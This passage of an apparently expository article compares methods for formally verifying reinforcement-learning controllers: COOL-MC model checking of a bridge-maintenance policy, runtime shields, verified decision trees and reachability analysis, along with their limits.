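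In a second paper called *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a network that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The network had four hidden layers of 512 neurons each. It reached 27,856 of the 156,579 states in the full model, and after 51 seconds the tool reported a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails. Under the best possible policy, that probability would be zero. A model checker that isn't given the network's choices can only calculate bounds like this on what any policy could achieve. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) found that it also runs out of memory sooner.

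COOL-MC can also test what influences the network's decisions by changing its inputs. When Gross changed the input so that it always indicated the last four years of the plan, the probability of failure rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the network schedules too little maintenance towards the end, when later failures no longer affect its reward. Replacing the exact condition of the first bridge with one of three rough grades made almost no difference.

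The tool requires discrete states and actions, a policy without memory, and a complete model of the environment. Gross invented some of the bridge deterioration rates in that model, so the 3.55% doesn't describe real bridges. The number of states is the main obstacle to larger problems, while the size of the network only affects how long each query takes.

### Choosing between them

| Route | What the result covers | Largest successful cases described here | Extra work at run time |
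|---|---|---|---|
| Shield (Zhu and colleagues) | Network and shield together, for unlimited time | 18 state variables; separately, a network with 2,100 neurons | Checking every action |
| Verified tree (König and colleagues) | The tree that replaces the network | 2 state variables for 200 steps | None |
| Reachability analysis (Akinwande and colleagues) | The network alone, for a fixed number of steps | 6 state variables for 50 steps | None |
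| State-by-state queries (Gross) | Exact failure probability of the network alone | 27,856 states, 2,048 neurons | None |

A shield offers the strongest safety guarantee for a large network that is already in use. Zhu and colleagues took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes to produce each shield in the main experiments, and the solver never had to analyse the network. Simple surrogates are generally quicker to check, as VIPER's timings for trees also showed. But the shield must stay in place, and it doesn't show whether the network would be safe without it. Direct verification is better for finding that out, wherever it is feasible.

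All of these methods need a model of the environment. Zhu and colleagues approximate continuous motion in steps of a hundredth of a second and replace some terms in the equations with polynomials. If the equations are unknown, they suggest estimating them from experiments, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate. A shield also needs the model while the system is running, to predict each next state, along with an accurate reading of the current state.

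Shields can be so cautious that they override harmless actions, and direct verification can be too cautious to certify a safe controller. Kresse and colleagues report a car controller that had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but did not pass verification. Changing its action in 39 cells was enough to prove it safe. Simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the changes may have removed rare failures or only compensated for an imprecise calculation.

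A shield also guarantees safety but not progress. In the convoy of eight cars, the network often chose another unsafe action right after an override, and the program had to correct it several times before it could continue safely. In a less favourable task, the program might have to keep control indefinitely, and the system would then perform no better than the program alone.

Networks that receive camera images are difficult to verify directly, which is why Geng and colleagues verified surrogates with physical inputs. COOL-MC could query such a network if someone supplied one image per state, but the same position can look different under different lighting. A shield avoids this problem in principle because it needs only the network's proposed action and the physical state. But if the shield estimates the position from the same camera, an error in the image can mislead both the network and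 the shield at the same time.
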